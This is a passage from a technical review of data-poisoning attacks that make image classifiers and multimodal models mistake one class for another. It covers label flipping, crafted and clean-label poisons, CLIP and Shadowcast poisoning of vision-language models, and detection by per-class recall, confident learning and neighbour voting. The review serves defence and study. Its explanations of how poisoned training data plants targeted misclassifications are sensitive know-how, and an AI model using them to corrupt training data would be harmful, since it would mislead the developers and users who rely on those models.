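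EPA is the same for every target class, so Xu and colleagues compare targets with two other measures, neither of which requires an attack. One of them, the poisoning distance, starts from a clean model with parameters *w*. The defender computes the gradient *g* of the loss for the chosen image with the wrong label. Moving the parameters against *g* is the quickest way to make the model accept that label. The distance is the smallest step *η* for which a model with parameters *w* − *ηg* gives the wrong answer. The attack should be easier when this distance is shorter.

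The budget lower bound estimates the smallest share of poison that could keep the model at those altered parameters. It relies on a 2023 theorem by Lu, Kamath and Yu. Clean training data would push the altered model back towards its old parameters, so the poison has to push equally hard the other way. There is a limit to how much each poisoned sample can contribute, so a stronger push from the clean data calls for more poison. In symbols,

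*τ* = max(⟨*w*ₚ, *G*⟩ ÷ *K*, 0)

where *w*ₚ is the list of altered parameters, *G* is the average gradient of the clean data at those parameters, the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and *K* depends only on the number of classes. The bound is a necessary condition, so exceeding it doesn't guarantee success.

For each source class, the next table compares the hardest target, which has the lowest average success rate, with the easiest, which has the highest. If a measure works, it should be larger for the hardest target. Asterisks mark the cases where it is smaller.

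| Source class | Success, hardest and easiest | Distance, hardest and easiest | Budget bound, hardest and easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 57%, 74% | 0.119, 0.105 | 0.24%, 0.19% |
| Car | 83%, 90% | 0.124, 0.112 | 0.17%, 0.10% |
| Bird | 60%, 84% | 0.114, 0.097 | 0.24%, 0.14% |
| Cat | 92%, 99% | 0.093, 0.095* | 0.05%, 0.04% |
| Deer | 86%, 99% | 0.123, 0.092 | 0.22%, 0.12% |
| Dog | 91%, 98% | 0.115, 0.102 | 0.10%, 0.25%* |
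| Frog | 83%, 98% | 0.137, 0.112 | 0.20%, 0.16% |
| Horse | 69%, 87% | 0.106, 0.137* | 0.08%, 0.12%* |
| Ship | 67%, 93% | 0.119, 0.085 | 0.34%, 0.23% |
| Truck | 80%, 95% | 0.125, 0.106 | 0.13%, 0.06% |

The choice of target class changed the average success rate by up to 26 points for ships and 17 points for planes. Individual images varied even more, with a standard deviation of 38 points for ships with the hardest target. Comparing only the highest and lowest of nine averages exaggerates the differences between targets, and chance alone could produce the 7-point gap for cars.

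Each measure ordered the two targets correctly for eight of the ten source classes. The distance failed for cats and horses, and the budget bound failed for dogs and horses. Random guessing would get at least eight of ten right about once in 18 tries, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence, especially since the two extreme targets should be the easiest to tell apart. The distance also compares source classes poorly. It was nearly the same for planes and dogs when each was paired with its hardest target (0.119 and 0.115), but the success rates were 57% and 91%.

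EPA did worse on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. Xu and colleagues took images from one source class, tried two target classes and altered 0.05% of the training set. For one target, the main attack's success rate was 66% for the most stable images, 84% for those in the middle and 25% for the least stable, which should have been the easiest to attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model had too few images per class to learn the classes properly, which would make its changing answers mostly noise. The score may be least reliable for classes with few samples, which are often the ones a defender worries about.

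### From one image to a whole class

The 93% for ships is an average over separate attacks, each designed to change the answer for one ship, so it isn't a success rate for attacks on the whole class. In *MetaPoison*, poison crafted against the whole bird class raised the error rate by only a few percentage points.

Carrying over the amount of poison from one kind of attack to another would be equally unsafe. For ten of the most stable images, increasing the poison from 1% to 5% of the training set raised the success rate only from 64% to 73%. Under the majority rule, the success rate of flipped labels is not limited in this way.

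Xu and colleagues left out the images of moderate stability, which make up most of each class, so the averages in the table are not class averages either. The order of the target classes is the result most likely to carry over to an attack on a whole class. If most ships are easiest to move into the same class, that class is a sensible first guess for an attack on all ships.

None of these studies ran a direct test, which would flip labels for all 90 source-target pairs and measure the attack success rate over each whole source class. With four flip fractions and three training runs for each, the test would take 1,080 runs, far fewer than the 72,000 attacks that Xu and colleagues ran.

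### Ranking pairs on a clean model

A defender should first list the class pairs whose confusion would cause harm, which requires knowing what the system is for. A bridge operator, for example, would list truck-to-car and ignore truck-to-bus. The confusion matrix of a clean model then gives the baseline confusion for each listed pair without extra work.

Poisoning distance can differ between class pairs that the model never confuses, which all score zero in the confusion matrix. Xu and colleagues needed 1.3 seconds to compute all nine distances for an image, so the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take under four hours. The budget bound takes about 30 seconds per image, or roughly 83 hours for the whole test set, and EPA takes 100 full training runs. A defender could average the distances over each class to rank all 90 pairs, but nobody has checked such a ranking against class-to-class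 attacks.

All of this assumes that the model is clean. If an attacker has already relabelled trucks as cars, the trained model will confuse the two, and the defender may think this is because they naturally look alike. Dey and Islam's count of lookalikes has the same weakness because it needs correct labels.

A low rank also doesn't make a pair safe. No truck in CIFAR-10 has mostly deer among its lookalikes, and a model trained on clean labels mistook only 0.1% of marked trucks for deer, but the trigger attack still raised that to 99.7%. The label check eliminated this attack, while about a quarter of the attack survived for the three pairs with counts above zero, whether the count was 72 or 265. This suggests spending human effort, such as a second annotator, on harmful pairs whose classes look alike, and relying more on automatic checks for the others. The suggestion is tentative because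 Dey and Islam tested only one of the 29 pairs with a count of zero.

For the few class pairs that matter most, the defender can measure vulnerability directly, instead of relying on proxies, by running the attack on a copy of the data. For example, the defender can relabel 10%, 20% and 40% of the training trucks as cars, retrain the model each time, and count how many test trucks it classifies as cars. Ranking pairs by proxy is more useful when there are hundreds of classes and retraining for every pair is impractical.

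## Attacks that alter the training inputs

Attackers who can only change labels have to flip a large share of the source class, because a wrong label counts for roughly as much as a correct one. Wrong labels are also easy to spot, since anyone who looks at a picture of a truck labelled "car" can see the mistake. An attacker who also alters the pictures can try to get around either problem. Some attackers craft pictures so that each wrong label does more damage. Others keep every label correct and change the pictures too slightly for a person to notice, which is called clean-label poisoning.

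### Breaking one class or promoting one class

Bingyin Zhao and Yingjie Lao tested crafted pictures with wrong labels in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*. One attacker they consider wants the classifier to assign every input to a single "supplanter" class, so that a military classifier would report a missile in every picture. Another wants the classifier to fail on one "victim" class and work normally on the rest, so that it would miss only missiles.

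A class-to-class attack combines parts of the supplanter and victim attacks, since the source class is the victim and the target class supplants only that class. Zhao and Lao's names for these two attacks are confusing. They call the supplanter attack error-generic and the victim attack error-specific. Under the 2017 definitions of Muñoz-González and colleagues, the supplanter attack would be error-specific because the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and the victim attack would be error-generic because the attacker accepts any wrong label.

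Each aim has its own measure, calculated class by class:

change-to-target rate = (samples assigned to the supplanter class after the attack − before it) ÷ all samples of the class

change-from-target rate = (samples classified correctly before the attack − after it) ÷ all samples of the class

"Target" means the wrong class in the first name and the true class in the second. For trucks read as cars, the change-to-target rate is the attack success rate minus the baseline confusion. The change-from-target rate is the fall in recall, so it can't exceed the recall that the class had to begin with. (The paper's printed formula for the second rate subtracts the other way round, but its tables give lost recall as a positive number.)

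A high change-from-target rate, like any fall in recall, does not show which other classes the members of a class were assigned to. One experiment in *MetaPoison*, for example, altered pictures of birds to make networks misclassify one chosen bird, without specifying a wrong class. Hardly any of the 20 trained networks still classified the bird correctly, but their predictions were spread over several classes, with no clear majority.

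### Making a truck look more like a truck

A trained network gives a picture of a truck a high score for "truck" and some score for "car", because parts of the truck look like parts of a car. Zhao and Lao reasoned that a picture with only truck features would do the most damage under the label "car", because the network would have to extend its idea of a car the furthest to fit it. They therefore alter the pixels of a truck picture to make this quantity as small as possible:

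*λ* × (score for "car") − (score for "truck")

The number *λ* sets the weight of the first score. The network scores the altered picture as a clearer example of a truck than the original. The attacker then labels it "car". Because the network that supplies the scores stays fixed, the attacker avoids the difficult two-level problem of predicting how each change to the poison would alter the finished model.

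This seems to contradict the advice for plain label flipping, which is that the most efficient trucks to flip are those that already look like cars. That advice assumes a classifier that decides each group of similar examples by a separate vote. A neural network uses the same parameters for all trucks, so a wrong label on a very typical truck can affect its answers for many others. Which approach works better probably depends on how far the effect of a wrong label spreads beyond similar examples in the network.

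When a network retrains on poison from only one class, such as trucks, its predictions for other classes shift too. It may start to call buses cars, for example. To make the network fail on trucks but not on other classes, Zhao and Lao build the poison from equal numbers of pictures from every class. Only the trucks get a wrong label. The other pictures keep their correct labels, and the attacker strengthens the features in them that are typical of their class, which helps the network keep classifying those classes correctly. Ordinary correctly labelled pictures might work too, but Zhao and Lao expect that this would take far more of them, and more training.

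### Results on digits, photographs and 1,000 classes

All their experiments start from a network that already works well and retrain it on a small set of new pictures, some of them poisoned. This resembles updating a finished model rather than training one on a poisoned dataset from the start.

The largest effects come from retraining on a single crafted picture. Zhao and Lao retrained a 99% accurate MNIST network on one crafted 6 labelled "4", and its error rate rose to 85.5%, compared with 19.0% after retraining on an ordinary 6 with the same wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 20% to about 70%, while plain label flipping and an older crafting method added only about 8 points. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 6.7%, and the change-to-target rate was 85.6%.

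These retraining sets contained no clean pictures to counteract the poisoned ones. The results therefore show that crafting increases the effect of a wrong label, but they don't show that one poisoned picture can ruin a network trained on thousands of clean ones.

Zhao and Lao also mixed poison into a retraining set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with "airplane" as the supplanter class. The network's original error rate was 19%. Poisoning 10% of the set raised it to 36.4% with crafted pictures and 19.7% with plain label flips. With 50% poisoned, the rates were 55.4% and 30.1%. It was hard to make the network mistake cars and ships for airplanes, and the researchers suggest that this is because they look similar to airplanes. If so, similarity can hinder this kind of attack, although it helped the attackers in Sun and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that removing the airplane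 features from a picture of a ship leaves fewer features for the network to associate with the wrong label.

In the CIFAR-10 test of the victim-class aim, trucks were the victim class, and the poisoned ones were labelled "airplane". The next table shows the loss of recall, in percentage points, when half of the 1,000 pictures were poisoned. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters.

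| Learning rate | Trucks, plain flips | Trucks, crafted pictures | Worst other class, plain flips | Worst other class, crafted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 4.5 | 27.8 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.00001 | 8.0 | 51.1 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.00004 | 25.5 | 66.6 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.0001 | 41.3 | 65.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Zhao and Lao base their main comparison on the second row, where crafting makes the attack more than six times as effective. They chose a low learning rate so that retraining alone would not disrupt the network. At the highest rate, crafted pictures do only 1.6 times as much damage as plain flips. For an attacker who doesn't know how the developer will retrain, crafting is useful mainly in case the developer uses a low learning rate.

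The correctly labelled pictures from other classes also mattered. In a third version, the researchers labelled every poison picture "airplane", whatever it showed. At the learning rate in the second row, recall fell by 18 points for trucks, but by 33 for deer and 22 for frogs. Averaged over all ten classes, it fell by about 15 points, compared with about 5.5 for the crafted attack that made the classifier fail on trucks.

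The 50% poisoning rate includes the correctly labelled pictures that protect the other classes. Of the 500 poisoned pictures, only 50 are mislabelled trucks, or 5% of the retraining set. The clean half should contain about 50 more trucks, so the flip fraction, the share of trucks with the wrong label, is roughly 50%. At a 10% poisoning rate, about one truck in ten had the wrong label, and truck recall fell by 7.9 points with crafted pictures and 1.8 points with plain flips.

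The crafted attack also did more damage when the retraining set was larger. With half the pictures poisoned each time, it lowered accuracy on trucks by 4.9 points with 100 pictures, 24.0 with 500 and 51.1 with 1,000. This may only be because larger sets meant more training steps. The network processed up to 128 pictures per step and made 20 passes, so it took about 20 steps on the smallest set and 160 on the largest.

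On ImageNet, Zhao and Lao added 100 poisoned pictures to 1,000 clean ones, and recall for the victim class fell by 62 points. The other classes were harder to protect than on CIFAR-10. The flip fraction is unknown because 100 pictures can't include one from each of the 1,000 classes, and the paper doesn't give the number from the victim class. They did not try to target a victim class on MNIST.

These results are the closest to class-to-class poisoning with crafted pictures, but they don't include an attack success rate. On CIFAR-10, the classifier probably mistook most of the misread trucks for airplanes, since all the mislabelled trucks had the label "airplane" and recall for real airplanes rose by 7 points. The exact number is unclear, and trucks to airplanes is the only pair on that dataset for which the paper reports a victim-class result.

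### Keeping the labels correct

Even a crafted picture of a truck looks wrong to a human reviewer if it is labelled "car". To get past review, a clean-label attacker uses correctly labelled pictures of cars and changes their pixels slightly, so that the network's features for them resemble those of trucks. The pictures still look like cars to a reviewer, but the network learns to connect truck features with the label "car". *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single altered picture can control the network's classification of one chosen test image when the developer adapts an existing network to a new task.

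Making the network misclassify a whole class is much harder. Even if the network treated each altered car exactly like an added truck mislabelled "car", the attacker would need more altered cars than there are correctly labelled trucks, for a well-separated class. In a balanced dataset, altering every car would only produce a tie. This assumption favours the attacker, because the altered pictures still look like cars and the network may use that.

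The researchers behind *MetaPoison* tested the same crafting method on goals of increasing breadth:

- more than ten altered versions of one test photograph
- five different photographs
- the whole class of birds
- all classes at once

Attacks with narrower goals reached success rates of 10% or more. The attack on all classes had about as small an effect as the one on birds, adding only a few percentage points of error. When the same method targeted one image at a time, poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 produced success rates of 40% to 90%.

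The paper's explanation is that an attack on a whole class has to satisfy too many constraints at once. The method simulates a few training steps on networks at different stages of training, and adjusts the poison to make those networks more likely to give the wrong answer. Every adjustment can be tailored to the target when it is a single test image, but an attack on all birds has to average over many images. A change that makes a network mistake a dark bird in the air for a dog may not work on a white bird on water, and some of the adjustments probably cancel out.

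The clean data is also harder to overcome, since there are thousands of correctly labelled birds and each altered picture may change only slightly. Adding more copies of the same poison may not help. When Zhao and Lao repeated one crafted picture 100 times in their supplanter attack, the error rate fell from 54.8% to 41.1%, and 500 copies did no better. They concluded that a poisoned set needs variety.

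### Altering the whole training set

Researchers have made classifiers consistently mistake one class for another without changing any labels, but only by altering every training picture. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) wanted to make data useless to anyone who copies it without permission. For instance, a social media company might alter users' photos before publishing them so that scrapers can't train on them.

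One attack used a network trained on clean data and changed each picture so that this network would mistake it for another class. The changes were at most 8 on the colour scale from 0 to 255. For every picture in a class, the target was the class three places later in the dataset's list. In CIFAR-10, this gave pictures of cats the features of frogs and pictures of frogs the features of trucks. Every picture kept its correct label.

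A new network trained on these pictures learned to associate frog features with the label "cat", so it tended to classify unaltered frogs as cats. Fowl and colleagues found that their poisoned networks confused the pairs of classes linked during crafting, but in the reverse direction. For one common type of network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.6% to 7.3%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 1.5%.

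A network can learn from features that a person cannot see. In another test, the researchers labelled the altered pictures to match their new features, then removed every picture that originally showed a cat. The network still learned to recognise cats from pictures of other things that had been altered to contain cat features.

This is class-to-class poisoning in every class at once, and anyone who checked the accuracy would notice it. It also works only when almost none of the training data is clean. When 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set was clean and 90% altered, accuracy was 85.3%, slightly better than the 82.3% from training on the clean tenth alone. (These runs apparently used a version of the attack that doesn't fix the wrong class.) With a fixed mapping, cats with frog features would outnumber clean frogs nine to one, so a network that followed the most common label for frog features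 would still call frogs cats. The high accuracy suggests that a network trained on some clean frogs can tell them apart from altered cats. An altered picture with a correct label is therefore probably a much weaker poison than a mislabelled frog.

An attacker who controls all the training pictures in one class can make a classifier worse at recognising that class without altering the others. Fowl and colleagues tested this on a face dataset by altering every training photo of 50 of its 10,575 people, or about 0.5%. The recogniser identified those 50 people correctly in 8% of cases, compared with 86% when it trained on clean photos. The paper reports recall but not which names the recogniser gave instead, so the result doesn't show that an attacker can make the recogniser mistake one person for a particular other person.

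The dilution result also limits how well this works as protection, because someone whose older, unaltered photos are already in a scraper's collection would probably remain recognisable.

Adversarial training, a common method, restored most of the accuracy. The developer keeps altering the pictures during training so that the network learns to ignore small changes. Fowl and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on fully poisoned CIFAR-10 data to 83.0%, while accuracy reached only 11.9% when the pictures were blurred instead. But adversarial training takes a lot of computation and can greatly reduce accuracy on clean data, from 76.1% to 47.9% for one ImageNet network.

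### Models that learn from pictures and text

Some image models learn from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. CLIP, a widely used example, turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers and learns to make the lists similar when a picture and a text belong together. It can then find the pictures that best fit a text, or classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best. A false caption in the training data therefore acts like a wrong label.

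In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) used false captions to make searches for one class return pictures of another. They paired texts about sheep with unaltered pictures of airplanes and added 125 such pairs to the data on which they retrained CLIP, making up 0.08% of that data. Afterwards, the top result was an airplane for 28% of new texts about sheep, and at least one airplane appeared in the top five for 86%. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before.

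The 28% is the closest of these figures to an attack success rate, because a search with one airplane among its five results may still rank a sheep first. For comparison, Yang and colleagues searched with randomly chosen texts, and an airplane came first in 2.4% of cases. Some of those texts may have been about airplanes, so the baseline rate of confusing sheep with airplanes could be lower.

The attack was also larger than the 0.08% figure makes it seem. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/125, so the test data probably has 125 texts about sheep. The labelled training data is the other half of the same collection and should have about as many, so the attacker added roughly one false pair for every correct sheep pair in the labelled data. The rest of the training data has no class labels and may include more sheep. On a second dataset, 1,420 false pairs linked boats to dogs. A dog appeared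 in the top ten results for 51.6% of boat texts, against 11.6% in the comparison, but it appeared in first place slightly less often than in the comparison.

A model like CLIP is trained by comparing pictures with text, so an altered picture needs suitable text. A reviewer could easily spot a picture of an airplane with a caption about sheep. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) focuses on poisoning the text, and also combines poisoned text with pictures crafted by MetaPoison's method.

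In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used clean-label poisoning against models that answer questions about pictures. In one experiment, they wanted the model to describe photos of Donald Trump as photos of Joe Biden. They took photos of Biden with captions that named him, then altered the pixels so that the model's image encoder would give them nearly the same features as photos of Trump. Each picture still matched its caption. They tested the poisoned models on 200 photos of Trump that they had not used to make the poison, so the attack targeted a whole class rather than one known image. In another experiment, they made the model mistake a car's engine warning light for its low-fuel light.

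Xu, Yao and colleagues report that adding as few as 50 poisoned samples to a clean set of 3,500 captioned pictures could be enough. That is surprisingly few given how little MetaPoison achieved against a whole class, but two differences may explain it. The developer in these experiments retrained only the part of the model that produces text and left the image part fixed, so the altered photos of Biden kept their resemblance to Trump throughout training. The clean set was also a general collection of pictures, which probably had few or no photos of Trump to counteract the poison. If the developer had included many clean photos captioned with his name, the attacker would probably have needed many more than 50 poisoned samples.

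## What overall accuracy misses and what exposes the attack

Most developers judge a newly trained classifier by its overall accuracy, and poisoning one class can leave that number almost unchanged. Since accuracy is the sum of every class's share of the test set times its recall, the fall that an attack causes has two parts:

fall in accuracy = (source class's share × fall in its recall) + Σ over the other classes of (share × fall in recall)

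The source class can't lose more recall than it had. If no other class gets worse, the attack therefore lowers overall accuracy by at most the source class's share of the test set times its clean recall. With ten equal classes, that is at most 10 points, even if the model misclassifies every source-class example. The actual drop is often smaller, as it was for the dogs in the 2020 federated experiments, because other classes can gain recall.

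This bound applies only to attacks whose damage stays within the source class, but Dahme omits that condition and says the bound holds for any architecture and any attack. One version of Zhao and Lao's attack on trucks lowered accuracy by about 15 points, although trucks were only one of ten classes, because it also damaged other classes. Dahme also calculates the bound from the class's share of the training data, which is correct only if the test set has the same mix of classes.

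### Forty-eight relabelled trucks

Dahme makes the clearest published claim that such an attack can be invisible. The experiment uses about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at intersections in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, trams 6.3%, and trucks and buses 2.7% each. Motorcycles and bicycles are slightly rarer. Dahme turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is over time, and trained a small convolutional network on these for 20 passes through the training data. The attacker relabels randomly chosen trucks as cars. Each row for poisoned data in the table below averages three training runs.

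| Trucks relabelled | Stated poisoning rate | Accuracy | Attack success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% (88.4–100%) |
| 96 | 1% | 87.4% | 94.9% (83.8–100%) |
| 192 | 2% | 86.4% | 95.7% (92.0–99.4%) |

In a second experiment, Dahme again relabelled 48 trucks and added a trigger, a white square of 12 by 12 pixels stamped into the corner of their spectrograms. Accuracy was 87.44%. The network classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars, both with and without the square. Dahme concludes that for a rare class the trigger is redundant and the attack becomes plain label flipping.

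The poisoned network clearly misclassifies most trucks, but it is much less clear how many the clean network recognised. A program that answered "car" to every recording would get the other five classes entirely wrong and still score about 84.4%, only about 3 points below the clean network.

The test set also seems to be very small. The figure of 94.87% is 37 out of 39, and 39 is 15% of the roughly 260 trucks in the data. Three runs with 39 test trucks each would also reproduce every average and interval in the table. If the other classes were split the same way, the whole test set has about 1,440 recordings. The printed intervals cover only differences between training runs. With so few trucks, a single result of 37 out of 39 has an uncertainty interval of about 83% to 99%.

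If the clean network recognised 35 of the 39 trucks, the poisoned network lost at least 33 correct answers, or 2.3 points of accuracy, and the second row should show about 85.3%, but it shows 87.6%. The clean network may have rarely recognised trucks, leaving few correct answers to lose. Or the poisoned network may have stopped mistaking cars for trucks and so gained correct answers. With over 1,200 test cars it could have gained enough, but the gain would have to match the loss almost exactly. Dahme says a loss of this size is below the variation between training runs, but gives no figure for that variation.

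The last row has a different problem, because it lists 192 relabelled trucks when the paper puts the number of training trucks at about 182. The attack may have reached trucks outside the training set, or the program may have relabelled every truck it could find. In the second case, the network had no training images labelled "truck", yet the attack success rate is the same as with 48 flips. A network trained with about 134 correctly labelled trucks would then be no better at recognising them than one trained with none.

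By the majority rule, 48 flips should not be enough for a well-separated class. They are 26% of the training trucks, and at that flip fraction the rule predicts success only on trucks that the clean model already finds nearly half as likely to be cars as trucks (a ratio of at least 0.47). Many trucks may well meet that threshold, since the data has 31 cars for every truck. But the clean attack success rate of "about 0%" implies a ratio below 1 for almost all of them, so for the rule to explain the attack, about 95% of the test trucks would have to fall between 0.47 and 1. Dahme instead suggests that too few correct trucks remained for the network to learn the class. That may be right, although the network had only about 150 bicycles to learn from, none of which had been tampered with.

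The truck row of the clean confusion matrix would settle this, but the paper doesn't include it. If the clean model labeled 35 of the 39 trucks "truck", the attack would be as strong as Dahme claims. If it already labeled most of them "car", the baseline of about 0% would be wrong and the attack would have added very little. If it labeled them "bus" or "tram", the attack would have replaced one wrong answer with another. An error-specific attacker would still want that result, and it would explain why accuracy didn't change.

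The trigger result is weak for a similar reason. The network already misclassified 37 of 39 unmarked trucks, so the square could affect at most two more, and the experiment can't show whether the trigger works. A confusion matrix would have exposed the attack in this experiment immediately, although Dahme's table of defences lists it as unable to catch the trigger attack.

### Recall by class, on independent labels

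The easiest check is to compute each class's recall and the full confusion matrix after every training run. This requires test labels that the attacker could not reach. Many developers don't have them because they label one collection and then split off part of it for testing.

Suppose an attacker relabels 60% of the trucks at random before the data is split into training and test sets, and the test set ends up with 100 trucks, 60 of them labelled "car". A model that calls all 100 of them cars is scored as correct on 60, so overall accuracy reflects only 40 of its 100 errors on trucks. Recall by class still exposes the attack, because the model gets none of the 40 trucks labelled "truck" right. But if the attacker relabels every fire engine and nothing else, the model learns that fire engines are cars, the test labels match its predictions, and no metric computed from those labels will show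 a problem.

Accidental errors already have this effect in a widely used benchmark. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The best reported accuracy on this benchmark is 98.8%. If the test labels are as bad as the rest, a model can score that high only by matching wrong labels on roughly 9% of the test documents, which the test counts as correct. This is possible partly because about 35% of the test documents have a near-duplicate in the training set.

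An independent test set doesn't have to be large, but it has to contain enough members of the source class. Suppose clean recall for trucks is known to be 90%. The developer sets an alarm at the number of misread trucks that a clean model would reach less than 5% of the time. The binomial distribution then gives the chance that the alarm goes off after a given fall in recall:

| Test trucks | Alarm at | 5-point fall | 10-point fall | 20-point fall | 40-point fall |
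|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 errors | 5% | 12% | 35% | 83% |
| 39 | 8 errors | 22% | 53% | 93% | over 99% |
| 100 | 16 errors | 43% | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 400 | 51 errors | 91% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Ten test images of trucks are enough to expose the near-total failure that Dahme reports, provided the clean network recognised trucks. Exposing a subtle attack takes hundreds of truck images. The number of car and bus images in the test set makes no difference.

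A developer who is worried about one particular error can detect an attack more reliably by watching that error's cell in the confusion matrix. If a clean model mistakes 1% of trucks for cars, four such errors among 100 trucks are suspicious. An attack that makes the model mistake another 5% of trucks for cars will produce at least four errors 86% of the time, while the alarm on recall would catch it 43% of the time. But a ten-class matrix has 90 such cells, and even a 2% false-alarm rate per cell would produce almost two false alarms per check, so this method works best for a short list of harmful errors.

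Rare classes take the most labeling to check. When trucks are 2.7% of the traffic, someone has to label about 3,700 random recordings to find 100 of them. Reviewing only the recordings that the model classifies as trucks would be much quicker, but it would miss the trucks that the attack causes the model to classify as cars. Another source, such as a weighbridge, may be able to identify trucks without the model.

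### Estimating which class is mislabelled as which

Recall by class shows that a model has gone wrong but not which labels to fix. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that searches the training labels themselves and needs no clean data. It works in four steps:

1. Split the training set into parts, and get the model's probabilities for each part from a copy trained on the others, so that no copy has memorised the labels it is checking.
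2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all samples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. If a sample's probability for some class reaches that class's threshold, count the sample as a true member of the class. If several classes qualify, take the most probable one.
4. Put the counts in a table with one row for each given label and one column for each estimated true class.

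A count of 300 in the "car" row and "truck" column means that about 300 samples labelled "car" are probably trucks, which is the pattern a class-to-class attack produces.

The thresholds matter most when the attack is large. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 trucks and 5,000 cars, and the attacker relabels a random 60% of the trucks as cars. A model that has learned these labels perfectly gives every truck a 40% probability of "truck" and a 60% probability of "car". A simple check for labels that disagree with the model's top answer would flag the 2,000 trucks whose labels are still right. But the threshold is 40% for "truck" and (5,000 × 100% + 3,000 × 60%) ÷ 8,000 = 85% for "car". Each relabelled truck meets the "truck" threshold but not the "car" threshold, so the method correctly counts it as a truck labelled "car".

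Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label and no others if each label is more likely to be given to a member of its own class than to a member of any other, and if errors in the model's probabilities stay within certain limits. An attack on most of a class can meet the first condition, as the example shows. But a real model's probabilities vary around their averages, so many relabelled trucks would fall just short of the threshold.

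The proof also assumes that the chance of mislabelling depends only on a sample's true class. Random flips satisfy this assumption, but relabelling all the fire engines as "car" violates it by targeting one kind of sample within a class. The model then gives fire engines a high probability of "car", so the method doesn't flag the false labels.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, the default version of Northcutt and colleagues' method found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Removing the flagged samples raised accuracy from about 78% to 91%. With 70% of labels wrong, accuracy stayed below 42% even after cleaning. The wrong labels were spread over many pairs of classes, so these tests don't show how well the method finds an attack on a single pair.

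On ImageNet, the largest count was 645 images labelled "projectile" that looked like missiles, followed by 539 labelled "tub" that looked like bathtubs. These counts come from overlapping categories, not attacks, but an attacker who relabelled half of an average-sized class would produce a count of about 645. Human reviewers found a real problem of some kind in 58% of a random sample of 500 flagged images. A developer can use the table to decide where to look, but a large count doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the data. An attack on two classes that nobody would confuse by accident, such as truck and deer, should stand out more clearly.

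A more recent test suggests that confident learning usually underestimates the number of wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that its estimates ranged from 70% to 101% of the true error rate on several noisy versions of CIFAR-10, and that 92% to 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On CIFAR-100N, where human annotators got 41.3% of the labels wrong, it estimated an error rate of 34.7%.

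*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many detectors on image and tabular data, including data in which the mislabelled examples from each class all had the same wrong label. No detector was best everywhere. The most reliable one averages the model's probabilities over all passes of a single training run and measures how far the given label's probability falls below that of the most likely other class. It takes less compute than confident learning, which needs several extra training runs. But it assumes that networks learn the common pattern before they memorise exceptions, so it can't be relied on once most trucks are labelled "car" and the wrong label has become the common pattern.

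All these methods are riskier for rare classes. A model that has seen few trucks gives many of them a high probability of "car", so a detector may flag trucks that are labelled correctly. Deleting 30 correctly labelled trucks from Dahme's 182 would remove a sixth of the class, while deleting 30 cars would remove only about half a percent of the cars. *CARE* (2026) notes that methods for noisy labels usually assume classes of similar size and tend to discard useful samples from small ones. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) found that automatic correction gets worse on rare classes and can even add wrong labels. Per-class thresholds help, and confident learning improved accuracy on Amazon reviews, 79% of which had five stars. But the smallest class there still had tens of thousands of reviews, so the result is weak evidence for a class of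 182. For a class that small, it is safer to have a person check every flagged label.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

A simpler defence applies the majority rule before training. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) gives each training sample the most common label among its *k* nearest neighbours if that label's share of the neighbours reaches a set threshold between 50% and 100%. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) uses a similar vote against altered pictures with correct labels. It compares samples by a network's features instead of their raw values, and removes a sample whose label differs from its neighbours' most common label instead of relabelling it.

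The binomial distribution gives this defence's error rate against random flips. If all of a truck's neighbours are trucks, the attacker has relabelled a quarter of them, and the threshold is 50%, the vote gives the wrong label for about 10% of trucks with 5 neighbours and about 3% with 11, so the repaired data would be much cleaner than the poisoned data. If the attacker has relabelled 60% of the trucks, the vote among 11 neighbours gives the wrong label for about 75% of them, so the defence would leave more trucks mislabelled than the attacker did.

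The method works best on wrong labels far from the boundary between two classes, where a sample's neighbours should all have the same label. *Label Sanitization* expects attackers to flip labels there because doing so causes the most damage to simple models. An attacker who labels trucks that look like cars as cars avoids this check, since many of their neighbours are cars anyway. Dey and Islam's label check had the same weakness with dogs and cats.

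Small groups can lose their correct labels even without an attack. If the training set has only five ambulances and the vote uses 11 neighbours, an ambulance can have at most four neighbours with its own label. If the other seven are trucks, the method relabels the ambulance as a truck. Lowering *k* protects small groups, but then an attacker needs to flip only a few labels to win the vote.

### Training on separate parts and voting

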